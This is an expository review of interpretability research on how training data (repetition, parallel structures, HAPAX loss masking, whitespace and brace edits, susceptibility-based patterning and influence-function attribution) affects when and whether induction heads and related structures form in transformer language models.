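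These speed-ups seem to conflict with the web-text experiment, in which Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition affected how steeply prefix-matching scores rose but had no significant effect on when the rise began. The results may differ because the two studies define emergence differently. Zucchet and colleagues date emergence in the key–value task by when accuracy reaches 5%, and a steeper rise would reach that threshold sooner even if it started at the same time.

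### Phrases that share a template

Text can also repeat a pattern without repeating the words. "Mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013" share a template, and learning to predict the end of one may help a model predict the end of the other. Chen, Zhao and colleagues called such pairs parallel structures and tested whether in-context learning depends on them (*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, 2024).

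To find the pairs of phrases, the researchers took one training step on an earlier phrase and measured how much the log-probability of a later phrase's last token rose. In the strongest pairs, they replaced the later phrase's last token with a random one, then continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. As a control, they made the same number of random replacements in random places.

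Across nine tasks that the models had to work out from examples, breaking up parallel structures reduced accuracy above chance by 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for the control. The drop was not only due to losing exact repeats. When pairs that ended in the same two tokens were left intact, accuracy still fell by 37.9%, and it fell by 81.8% on a task that required only copying.

The random control makes it unlikely that general noise explains the loss. But these models had already learned from ordinary text, and the altered text taught them that parallel phrases were a poor guide to what came next. The experiment therefore shows that new data can undo in-context learning, but not that a model trained on the altered text from scratch would never acquire it. It also measured only task performance, not which heads had changed.

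### Passages repeated across the corpus

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues ran the classic experiment on duplicated text in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained models on 100 billion tokens. In their main runs, 90% of these tokens were unique and the rest were repeats of a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform about as well as one half its size.

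The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. A large subset repeated a few times is too big to memorise, and a tiny subset repeated thousands of times takes up little capacity. In between, memorising is possible but expensive. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate why training might favour it anyway. A model of 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half its size about 2.2. If memorising the repeated tenth of the data costs half the model's effective size, the average loss is

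$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is lower than 2.0, even though the model has become worse on all the text it has not memorised.

Repeated data damaged copying more than general performance. The researchers measured copying by the model's loss on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats, models copied as badly as ordinary models up to three times smaller, while their general test loss matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. Prefix-matching scores also fell disproportionately, by the equivalent of a 32% reduction in model size on average, though only when the repeated share was low.

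After several mentions of the Dursleys, a two-layer model trained on unique data assigned a 68% probability to "ley" in "unDursleyish", compared with 0.4% for one trained on repeated data. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in another two-layer model, a head that stores common sequences with gaps had replaced the induction head. They could not confirm the mechanism because their closer analysis didn't settle whether the induction head was less active or other heads were interfering with it.

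These figures are several years old and specific to runs of that length. Hernandez and colleagues note that large models usually train on more data, and that training past the peak reduces the damage. Repetition across a corpus can also build structure, as it did in the key–value experiments, though the repeated keys there had no fixed answer for the model to memorise. Zucchet and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeating the biographies of certain people helped the circuits for recalling facts from the weights form faster. So duplicated passages probably favour circuits for stored knowledge, and weaken copying when the two compete for capacity. Even in their simplest task, Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition across samples helped only temporarily, because it slows learning in the long run.

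### HAPAX: training without a reward for copying

Wang and Murfet kept induction heads from forming in small models by excluding strong induction patterns from the loss. Preventing induction heads might also stop other abilities from developing, since Olsson and colleagues had suggested that these heads underlie much of in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in larger models with a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

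HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but excludes a token from the loss if it completes a pair that has already appeared in the context. In "the cat sat and the cat slept", the second "cat" doesn't count, because "the cat" has occurred before. "Slept" does count, and copying would wrongly predict "sat" there. Every token that an exact copy would predict correctly is excluded, so copying a pair is always wrong on the tokens that count. HAPAX therefore penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it.

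Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens, and compared it with an ordinary model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them abruptly. Only one did so under HAPAX, and its score rose gradually. Two more seeds, run on different hardware, gave 8 and 9 such heads in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 under HAPAX. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

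The number of excluded tokens does not explain this. A control model trained with equally many tokens excluded at random repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps. The ordinary model reached 93.7% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The control run ended there, but copying had already emerged in the ordinary model by then.

Accuracy fell sharply on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, for example from 94.9% to 19.1% at choosing the first of three listed items. Şahin and colleagues were more interested in *abstractive* tasks, in which the model sees five examples and must produce something new, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense. They ran these tasks twice, and the second time they made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

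| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The overall averages are hard to interpret because each version of the test favours one of the models. In sentiment classification, the right label has usually appeared among the examples, which helps a model that copies, while excluding it helps a model that has learned to avoid repetition. The scores for word forms and translation are more informative because they hardly depend on the version. HAPAX did somewhat better on both tasks, although both models had very low accuracy in translation. Its advantage could come from making fewer mistaken copies, but it is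 hard to reconcile with the idea that these abilities depend on a full set of induction heads. The abilities also appeared at about the same point in training in both models, and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded tokens that were similar to a copy, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, but the model still named capitals almost as well as the ordinary model (29.1% against 29.6%). Excluding this many tokens probably removes useful training signal as well as the reward for copying.

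Other structures still developed under HAPAX, which largely removed the reward for copying. Function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, formed, and ablating them reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks. In the ordinary model, ablating just the two strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to nearly zero, whereas under HAPAX accuracy fell gradually as the researchers ablated more of them. Ordinary models have the same kinds of head, so this is not clear evidence of new structure. It suggests that structures which normally develop alongside induction heads don't need them, and that their organisation can change when the reward for copying is removed.

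Some prefix matching survived too, and it may arise even when training does not reward it. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a trained layer that contained previous-token heads and inserted it into a randomly initialised model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Weak prefix matching can therefore appear as soon as information about previous tokens is available, so a small rise in the score does not necessarily mean that a copying circuit is forming.

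Suppressing induction heads directly worked much less well than changing what the training rewarded. Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried adding a penalty for the prefix-matching pattern to the ordinary loss. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model still learned to copy random sequences by attending one position away from the usual place. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training.

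## Removing one pattern and adding another: the whitespace and bracket experiments

Wang and colleagues discovered the spacing fin in the UMAP picture of their small model. Wang and Murfet later retrained that model twice, once to remove the fin and once to create a similar one for brackets. They chose the new training data by hand, guessing from the picture which pattern in the text caused the fin and editing the text accordingly. The two experiments therefore test a premise of their method, that changing the data changes structure in ways susceptibilities can detect. They don't test the calculation the method uses to choose data, so Wang and Murfet call them sanity checks and put them in an appendix. But they matter more to the question of whether data can create structure than the main experiments do, because the main experiments strengthen or select structures that ordinary training already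 produces.

### How the spacing fin forms

A whitespace token consists only of spaces, newlines, tabs or similar characters. At step 900 of training, these tokens were scattered along the length of the serpent-shaped picture. From about step 1,000 they moved towards its tail, the end with the tokens that most attention heads express. By step 9,000 a group of them had separated from the body. The group had rejoined the body on one side by step 17,500 and on the other by the end of training, forming the fin.

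Every token in the fin comes right after other whitespace. The further a token lies from the body, the more whitespace tokens precede it on average. In a line of code indented by 20 spaces, the third space would tend to lie near the body and the fifteenth further out. Some tokens on the rim come after hundreds of spaces. On the side nearer the tail, the runs get shorter until the fin merges with ordinary single spaces. The other side has runs that end in a newline, and these merge with ordinary newlines.

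This shape is probably not an artifact of UMAP. The break at step 9,000 was still there when Wang and colleagues nearly tripled the number of neighbours that UMAP uses. They also averaged the 16 original susceptibilities over whitespace tokens with longer and longer runs before them, up to 80 tokens, and these averages also change with the length of the run. However, the fin is a small part of the variation. The first three principal components, which don't show it, cover 98.4% of the variance, so most of what separates it must lie in the remaining 1.6%.

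Wang and colleagues trained four models from different seeds, and all four developed a spacing fin. The tokens first broke away from the body in only two of them, so the fin can form without that step. The researchers examined only the first seed closely and don't know why the others differ.

They suggest that the ordering reflects some way of counting whitespace tokens, though they have no mechanism for it.

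But tokens can line up by run length without the model keeping a count. Once a run of spaces is long enough, another space is almost certain, and the loss on it stays close to zero however the researchers disturb a head's weights. The token's susceptibility then loses its dependence on the token:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L)\ \longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\ L) \qquad \text{as } \ell_{xy} \to 0 \text{ throughout the cloud}$$

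All highly predictable tokens therefore approach the same point. If spaces get easier to predict as a run goes on, they will approach it in order of run length. Comparing equally predictable tokens from different places in a run would show whether counting explains anything that predictability does not.

### Collapsing the runs of spaces

To stunt the fin, Wang and Murfet collapsed runs of spaces in the training text, so a line indented by 20 spaces kept only one. They left tabs alone, so some runs of whitespace remained. They trained a model with the same architecture on the edited text and measured its susceptibilities on the original text, which contained long runs of spaces absent from its training data.

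The fin lost its shape. Its tokens moved towards the tail and spread out, and long runs of whitespace no longer connected smoothly to single spaces on one side and newlines on the other. The retrained model had slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text, but almost the same loss on text with the runs collapsed, so the damage seems to affect little besides runs of whitespace.

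Wang and Murfet also averaged the susceptibilities over each broad type of token. Whitespace tokens changed most, as intended, but numeric tokens also changed noticeably. This may be because numbers in tables and code often follow runs of spaces, though Wang and Murfet don't investigate the cause.

Both pictures use the same test text, so the difference between them must come from training. Wang and Murfet show only one model trained on collapsed text, but luck is not a very likely explanation when all four ordinary seeds grew a fin. If half of all seeds failed to grow one, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 1 in 16.

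### Adding runs of braces

For the second experiment, Wang and Murfet started again from the original training text and turned about half of the closing braces, chosen at random, into runs of 1 to 50. Every length was equally likely, so the average run had 25.5 braces. Each original brace therefore became, on average,

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \frac{1+50}{2} = 13.25$$

braces. A file with 100 closing braces would end up with about 1,325, and at least 92% of them would come directly after another brace. These figures count characters. If the tokenizer merges neighbouring braces, there are fewer tokens.

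The added braces don't close anything, and nothing earlier in the text indicates how long a run will be. The model can only learn the statistics of the runs. Ignoring braces that were already next to each other in the original text, the chance that another brace follows is:

| Braces so far | 1 | 2 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another | 49% | 98% | 96% | 91% | 83% | 50% | 0% |

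After the second brace, a model that always expects another one will be right most of the time. Keeping a count helps mainly near the end, and the benefit is easy to work out. Take a brace that Wang and Murfet did replace with a run. At every point the model has to predict whether the run will continue. If it keeps a perfect count, its losses on these predictions add up to an average of $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ over the run. If it doesn't count, the best it can do is to assume the same chance of stopping, $1/25.5$, after every brace, and its average total is

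$$24.5 \times \ln\frac{25.5}{24.5} + \ln 25.5 \approx 4.22$$

Counting saves only about 0.31 per run, or 0.012 per brace. With so small a saving, it wasn't obvious in advance that the model would learn to track the length of a run instead of using the simpler rule, which works without counting.

The retrained model developed what looks like a second fin. It projects from the front end of the serpent, and the number of brackets before a token increases along it, much as the number of whitespace tokens increases along the spacing fin.

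On the original text, the retrained model's loss followed almost the same curve as the original model's, so the many extra braces did little harm to what the model learned about ordinary text. But this doesn't show that the new fin is useful. Any benefit should appear inside the long runs, and Wang and Murfet don't report how well either model predicts those.

### Did training create the bracket fin?

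The January 2026 version of Wang and Murfet's paper does not establish their claim to have created new structure, because it compares a picture of the original model on the original text with a picture of the bracket-trained model on the edited text. Long runs of closing braces are rare in ordinary text, so the first picture contains hardly any tokens that could form a bracket fin. The original model might have arranged such tokens in the same way if the text had included them.

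This is plausible because the original model has induction heads. A run of braces is about the simplest induction pattern, since the current brace has occurred before and another brace followed it. The longer the run, the more earlier examples an induction head can attend to. The original model may therefore become more confident as a run continues, even though it saw few long runs in training, and its susceptibilities could change gradually along with its confidence.

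Separating the effect of training from the effect of the evaluation text requires measuring both models on both texts. Wang and Murfet show two of the four combinations.

| | Original text | Text with added runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No bracket fin | Not shown |
| Bracket-trained model | Not shown | Bracket fin |

The more informative missing test is to run the original model on the text with added runs. If its responses to braces had no particular order there, training must have produced the ordering, and the result would be good evidence that training can create structure, once other seeds confirmed it. If the original model showed an equally clear fin, it would already have had whatever produces the ordering, and the added training data would not have been necessary. If it ordered only the first few braces, training would have extended an arrangement that already existed in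 a weaker form.

The other missing picture, of the bracket-trained model on the original text, could show whether the model's new arrangement also affects brackets in ordinary code. A fin would suggest that it does, but the absence of one would mean little because the text contains so few long runs of brackets.

The comparison needs care because the text can affect a susceptibility in two ways. It supplies the tokens that researchers measure, and it can also be the text used to compute the average loss $L$ that defines the cloud of weight settings. Researchers could separate these effects by computing $L$ on the same text throughout and changing only the tokens they measure. They could also plot each head's average susceptibility against the number of braces so far, as Wang and colleagues did for whitespace, instead of comparing two UMAP pictures.

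None of this would take much compute. Wang and Murfet estimate that one picture takes about 40 million forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a piece of text. That is nearly three times the compute used to train the small model, but the two missing pictures together would need only about 1% of the 7.7 billion passes used in the induction experiment.

The whitespace experiment partly answers the objection. The model trained on collapsed text was evaluated on text with long runs of spaces, and it didn't arrange them into a coherent fin, so long runs in the evaluation text aren't enough to produce one. This also counts against the explanation based on induction heads, since the collapsed training text still contained plenty of other repetition, and the model presumably still formed those heads.

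Still, the stunted model is a poor substitute for the missing comparison because it had learned very little about long runs of any kind. The original model had trained on many long runs of spaces and might have learned something general about runs that it could apply to braces.

The same mismatch makes it hard to judge the side effects. Wang and Murfet report a change in numeric tokens for the bracket-trained model too, but they measured that model on the edited text and the original model on the original text, so some of the change could come from the difference in text. The stunted model doesn't have this problem, because they measured it and the original model on the same text.

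The bracket result also rests on a single retrained model, whereas the induction experiment used four seeds for each condition. Wang and Murfet presented a version of their paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and its abstract and lay summary describe the induction and parentheses experiments but mention neither fin. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes all earlier demonstrations of the method as limited to small transformers and synthetic tasks. It applies the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. It repeats its main experiment with five seeds, which is more rigorous, but its targets are losses on a benchmark, not the internal arrangement of any kind of token. Gordon and colleagues recognised the clusters in larger language models, so fins are worth looking for there too, but those models were trained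 on unaltered text, so they aren't evidence of what adding runs of braces does.

### Do brackets reuse the machinery for whitespace?

Even if the missing comparison showed that the original model does not order long runs of braces, the new fin could still depend on machinery the model had already developed for whitespace. The added text would then have taught the model to apply an existing way of counting to a new kind of token. That would be a new arrangement of responses, but a smaller change than building a counter from nothing.

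*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a fairly simple way for an attention head to measure how far the current position is from the start of a line. The head gives each token since the last newline a fixed share $\alpha$ of its attention, and the newline gets the rest. After $j$ tokens, the newline's share is $1-\alpha j$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it falls to 0.5 after ten tokens and to zero after 20, so a single head can count only a limited number of tokens. In the language model the paper examines, several heads use the newline roughly like this, each over a different range of distances, so together they cover longer lines.

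A head could measure a run of spaces or braces in a similar way, with the last token before the run in place of the newline. Suppose the head ignores the rest of the context and gives that earlier token $r$ times as much attention as each of the $k$ identical tokens in the run. The earlier token's share is then

$$\frac{r}{r+k}$$

With $r = 10$, the share is 0.91 after one token, 0.5 after ten and 0.2 after 40. If the head treats any repeated token as part of a run, it will work for braces without further training. If it recognises only spaces, training on braces would have to change it or create another head. Nobody has shown that the small model contains such a head, but the sketch explains why one counter could serve both purposes.

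There is good evidence that a much larger model reuses its counters. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They then copied the internal activity that represented a shorter target length from one run of the model into another, a method called patching. This made the model much more likely to produce the last word early. They traced the effect to three attention heads in one layer, whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches.

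The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. At the closing delimiters of the first two strings, they inserted activity from a prompt with strings of only 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. They also searched ordinary text for other uses of these heads and found the heads involved in formatting tables and predicting where quoted tweets end.

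This shows that counters can be shared, but Llama is more than 20,000 times larger than Wang and Murfet's model, and its tasks differ from theirs. A countdown needs a target, which indented code often provides because a line tends to begin about as far in as the line above it. The inserted braces have no target apart from the maximum of 50. If the small model handles whitespace by matching earlier indentation, that mechanism would help little with braces, whereas a general measure of the run's length so far would transfer easily. Alternatively, the bracket fin could have grown out of the original model's three bracket heads.

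Researchers could look for shared machinery by ablating each head of the bracket-trained model in turn and comparing the damage inside runs of spaces with the damage inside runs of braces. With only 16 heads, some overlap is likely by chance, so patching would be more convincing. Researchers could identify the part of the model's activity that varies with run length and copy it from the 45th space in one run to the tenth brace in another. In the training text, the chance that a run of braces stops is about 2% after ten braces and 17% after 45. If the copied activity moved the model's prediction from about 2% towards 17%, that would show that spaces and braces share a representation of length.

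Comparing the susceptibilities would take less work, though it would only give a hint. If the same heads track runs of spaces and runs of braces, the 16 susceptibilities should shift in a similar direction as either kind of run gets longer. But all highly predictable tokens approach the same point anyway, so the comparison would have to use spaces and braces that the model predicts equally well.

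Retraining could also test whether the bracket fin needs the whitespace machinery to form. With tools they already have, Wang and Murfet could collapse the runs of spaces, as in the first experiment, and also shorten any natural runs of braces. They would then train one model on this text, which has neither pattern, and another on the same text with the long runs of braces added.

If the second model developed a bracket fin as readily as a model trained on both patterns, then learning about runs of spaces would not be a precondition. If it developed none, or developed one much later, the original bracket experiment would have depended on whitespace already in the text. If even the model trained on neither pattern put braces in order when it was first evaluated on them, the ordering would have to come from something more general, such as induction heads or predictability. Even if a bracket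 fin can form alone, it might share heads with the spacing fin when the text contains both patterns, so the patching experiment would still be useful after retraining.

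## Changing how strongly and how early induction heads form

Wang and Murfet chose the new training data for the two fin experiments by looking at a picture, but two other methods calculate which data to use. Wang and Murfet's patterning works backwards from measured susceptibilities to the data. Mechanistic data attribution, introduced by Chen and colleagues, estimates how much each training sample contributes to one component of the model. Both groups tested their methods on induction heads. Because these heads are easy to recognise and form reliably in ordinary training, they are useful for testing whether data control how strongly and how early a structure forms. The tests give little evidence about whether data can create a structure that would not otherwise form.

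### Working backwards from structure to data

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond to slightly more weight on one piece of data. When several weights change at once by small amounts, the responses add up. Let $dh_k$ be the change in the weight of data pattern $k$, and $d\mu_i$ the resulting change in the measured property of component $i$. Then

$$d\mu_i = \sum_k \chi_{ik}\,dh_k, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

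Each row of this response matrix is a component and each column a piece of data, and the equation omits the constant factor $n\beta$.

Patterning starts from a desired $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$. The small model has 16 heads and trains on millions of tokens, so there are 16 equations with millions of unknowns, and usually infinitely many solutions. Wang and Murfet take the smallest one, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum. Any part of $dh$ that no component responds to would make the change larger without bringing the target closer, so the smallest solution has no such part. It must therefore be a weighted sum of the rows of $\chi$, which means that $dh = \chi^T a$ for some vector $a$. Substituting this into $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ gives $\chi\chi^T a = d\mu$, and so

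$$dh = \chi^T(\chi\chi^T)^{-1}\,d\mu = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

The matrix $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. The formula in the middle works only if no component's row is a combination of the others. Otherwise, the general definition of the pseudo-inverse still applies and gives the closest achievable result.

A made-up example with two heads and two data patterns shows what can go wrong:

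$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both heads respond almost equally to both patterns. Increasing each pattern's weight by 0.1 raises both heads by 0.19, since $1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Raising the first head by 0.19 and lowering the second by the same amount requires weight changes of $+1.9$ and $-1.9$, which are 19 times as large. If these numbers are fractions of each pattern's original weight, a change of $-1.9$ is impossible, because $-1$ already deletes the pattern. The assumption that the changes are small would also fail long before that.

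If all four entries are 1.0, every change of data moves both heads by the same amount, so no re-weighting can raise one and lower the other. The pseudo-inverse returns zero for that target. If the target is to raise only the first head by 0.2, it returns an increase of 0.05 for each pattern, which raises both heads by 0.1, the closest achievable result with the available data.

The singular value decomposition separates these cases in a matrix of any size:

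$$\chi = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^T, \qquad dh = \sum_{\sigma_\alpha > 0} \frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,(u_\alpha \cdot d\mu)\,v_\alpha$$

Each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern across the data, $u_\alpha$ is the pattern of responses it produces across the components, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is how strongly the two are coupled. In the first example, $\sigma$ is 1.9 for the heads moving together and 0.1 for the heads moving apart. Gordon and colleagues use the same decomposition to pair patterns in text with parts of a model.

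The small model resembles the first example, because its heads mostly respond alike. PC1, the response they share, accounts for 95.75% of the variance in Wang and Murfet's measurements, and PC2 accounts for 2.24%. Each share is proportional to the square of the coupling, so moving the model a given distance along PC2 requires a data change about 6.5 times as large as the one needed to move it the same distance along PC1. For PC5, the factor is about 20.

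None of this predicts that a new structure will appear. Susceptibilities are first-order estimates around a trained model's existing weights, so they provide little information about a circuit that the model has not begun to form. The target $d\mu$ also has to be a change in something researchers already measure, so they can't aim for a circuit they have not yet observed in any model.

Wang and Murfet also went beyond the equation by using susceptibilities measured in the trained model to re-weight the data for new models that started from random weights. The equation describes how the trained model would shift, not what a new model will learn, so the success of the re-weighting is an empirical finding.

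### Re-weighting induction patterns

Baker and colleagues had already matched PC2 to the induction circuit, so Wang and Murfet set the target to $u_2$, the direction of PC2 among the heads. The solution is then proportional to $v_2$, with no further inversion needed, and a token's position along PC2 determines how its weight should change.

Tokens that complete an induction pattern lie at the negative end. In an abstract about the enzyme phospholipase, for example, the most negative stretches are rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onwards. If $p$ is a token's position along PC2, its weight in the loss is

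$$c(p) = \begin{cases} a & p \le -2 \\ 1 + (a-1)\,|p|/2 & -2 < p < 0 \\ 1 & p \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The researchers set $a$ to 0, 1, 2 or 4. With $a = 0$, tokens at $-2$ or below don't count, and a token at $-1$ counts half. The exact solution would also change the weights of tokens with positive values, such as word endings, but the researchers did not change those weights.

They trained four models with each setting. To save compute, they measured only enough tokens for about 4,000 training steps and repeated that data until about step 20,000.

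| Weight on strong induction patterns | Induction heads | PC2's share of variance (first seed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely absent | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than baseline | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger than baseline, often three | 2.16% |

Scores for previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. With a weight of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth as large as in the baseline models. With weights of 2 and 4, they ended only slightly higher than in the baseline but rose noticeably sooner.

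PC2's share of the variance shows when the circuit is missing but does not measure how strong it is. The share is lower at a weight of 4 than in the baseline, even though those models often have more induction heads. It also depends on how much everything else varies, and each figure comes from a single seed. Wang and Murfet conclude only that the circuit forms in these models as expected.

A weight of 0 may only delay induction heads, not prevent them forever. In the original model, prefix-matching scores rose mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500, so a run of 20,000 steps leaves little time for a late start. Wang and Murfet describe the effect as delaying or preventing the circuit. Besides removing the reward for copying, the zero weight may actively discourage it, because the tokens that still count include many that copying would get wrong, as with HAPAX.

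Re-weighting the loss in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. With one seed per setting, the baseline model had the lowest test loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. This is unsurprising, since only the baseline trains on exactly the loss that the test measures. A stronger induction circuit therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting text. The loss curves mostly separated at about the time the circuit normally forms, but the curve for a weight of 4 separated sooner, either because the circuit forms earlier or because the change to the loss is more extreme.

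Şahin and colleagues report a similar penalty in their one-billion-parameter models. After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.67 with ordinary training and 3.76 with HAPAX. Excluding the same number of tokens at random raised the loss only to 2.70, so nearly all of the increase with HAPAX came from which tokens it excluded rather than how many.

That random control also supplies a comparison missing from the patterning experiment. Wang and Murfet compared their four settings with one another, but not with an equally large re-weighting of other tokens, and they did not compare PC2 with a simple rule for picking out repeated pairs. HAPAX uses such a rule and suppresses most induction heads without measuring susceptibilities. So the experiment shows that PC2 can identify effective tokens, but for this circuit a method that needs much less computation might have worked as well.

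### The cost of measuring every token

Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the approximately 15 million used to train the small model.

Wang and Murfet expect the ratio of measurement compute to training compute to improve in larger models. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens in a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to it. But this experiment needed a value for every token in the training data. If the number of measured tokens also grows with the model, measurement compute grows with the square too, and the ratio doesn't improve. Their more promising suggestions, which avoid this problem, are to train a second model to predict the susceptibilities or to re-weight the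 data only during short critical periods of training.

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the design that needs more compute. For their reward model, Wang and colleagues calculate a separate covariance for every training pair and score it against the desired shift.

Larger models also make it harder to keep the samples near the trained weights, as the theory requires. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that, with standard settings, the sampler moved the weights of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times their magnitude and changed its predictions. Confining the samples strongly enough to prevent this made the estimates reflect only the confinement, not the data.

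### Tracing a head back to its training samples

Chen and colleagues start from influence functions, a statistical method for estimating what would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training data, and suppose that the weights $\theta$ minimise it. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to sample $z$, whose own loss is $\mathcal{L}(z)$. The weights shift by $\Delta\theta$ until the total gradient is zero again:

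$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $f(\theta)$ measures something of interest about the model, the shift changes $f$ by $\nabla f^T\Delta\theta$. Mechanistic data attribution restricts the whole calculation to the weights $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ of one component:

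$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}\mathcal{L}(z)^{T}\;\hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f$$

A positive score means that giving the sample more weight in training should increase $f$. Suppose a head has only two weights, the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and increasing either weight raises $f$ at a rate of 2. A sample whose loss falls at a rate of 1 as the first weight increases has an influence of $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$. If its loss instead falls at a rate of 1 as the second weight increases, its influence is $2 \times 1/0.5 = 4$, because changing the second weight raises the loss on the rest of the data much less.

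Real heads are much larger. The matrices that determine where a single head attends in Pythia-14M contain 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has about 67 million entries. Chen and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC, a standard technique that estimates each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

For induction heads, $f$ measures how much the head's output raises the score of the token that copying would predict, on sequences of random tokens with repeats. When the researchers instead measured where the head attends, the samples they found were less effective at promoting induction heads.

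The estimate counts only direct effects on the chosen component, so it misses samples that help an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on. Its derivation also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but Chen and colleagues apply the estimate while the heads are still forming. The scores are therefore best treated as a ranking to test by retraining.

The two methods are closely related, although they come from different traditions. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes Bayesian influence functions, which replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance over sampled weights, much like a susceptibility. Hoogland says this version scales better with model size but worse with dataset size. The patterning experiment needed so much compute because of the size of its dataset.

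### Deleting and duplicating influential samples

For each of the four Pythia models they retrained, Chen and colleagues scored every training sample in the period when the induction heads form. In the 14-million-parameter model, this period runs from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and includes 1,024,000 samples. It starts earlier in the other three. In one set of runs, the researchers excluded the gradients of the 100,000 most influential samples. In another, they inserted second copies of those samples at step 900. The numbers for the other models were similar.

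Deletion held back previous-token heads as well as induction heads, and duplication made both form earlier. The researchers also checked that the heads with higher scores copied tokens. In the smallest model, switching off the target head lowered the score of the correct token, and the size of this drop tracked the prefix-matching score over training.

Many of the most influential samples were LaTeX, XML, computer code or database records, and some were a short meaningless string repeated many times. In OLMo-2, a family of larger language models, the top samples included a list of search phrases for the same antacid tablets, each with a different misspelling. Chen and colleagues traced samples in OLMo-2 but did not retrain it, so there is no direct evidence that such lists make its induction heads form earlier.

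The method does more than find repeated text. The researchers compared the influential samples with a control set that had the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and similar sources and predictability, and the influential samples still had a larger effect. The comparison doesn't identify what else about them matters. One candidate is how reliably a repeated token predicts the next one, which Aoyama and colleagues found to matter as much as how often tokens repeat.

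Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, so the samples seem to support the mechanism wherever it forms. In the 14-million-parameter model, every head's score changed by about 0.1 or less, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker, with one score falling by 0.26, while others became stronger. Tracking a single head in a larger model can therefore be misleading, because another head may take over its role.

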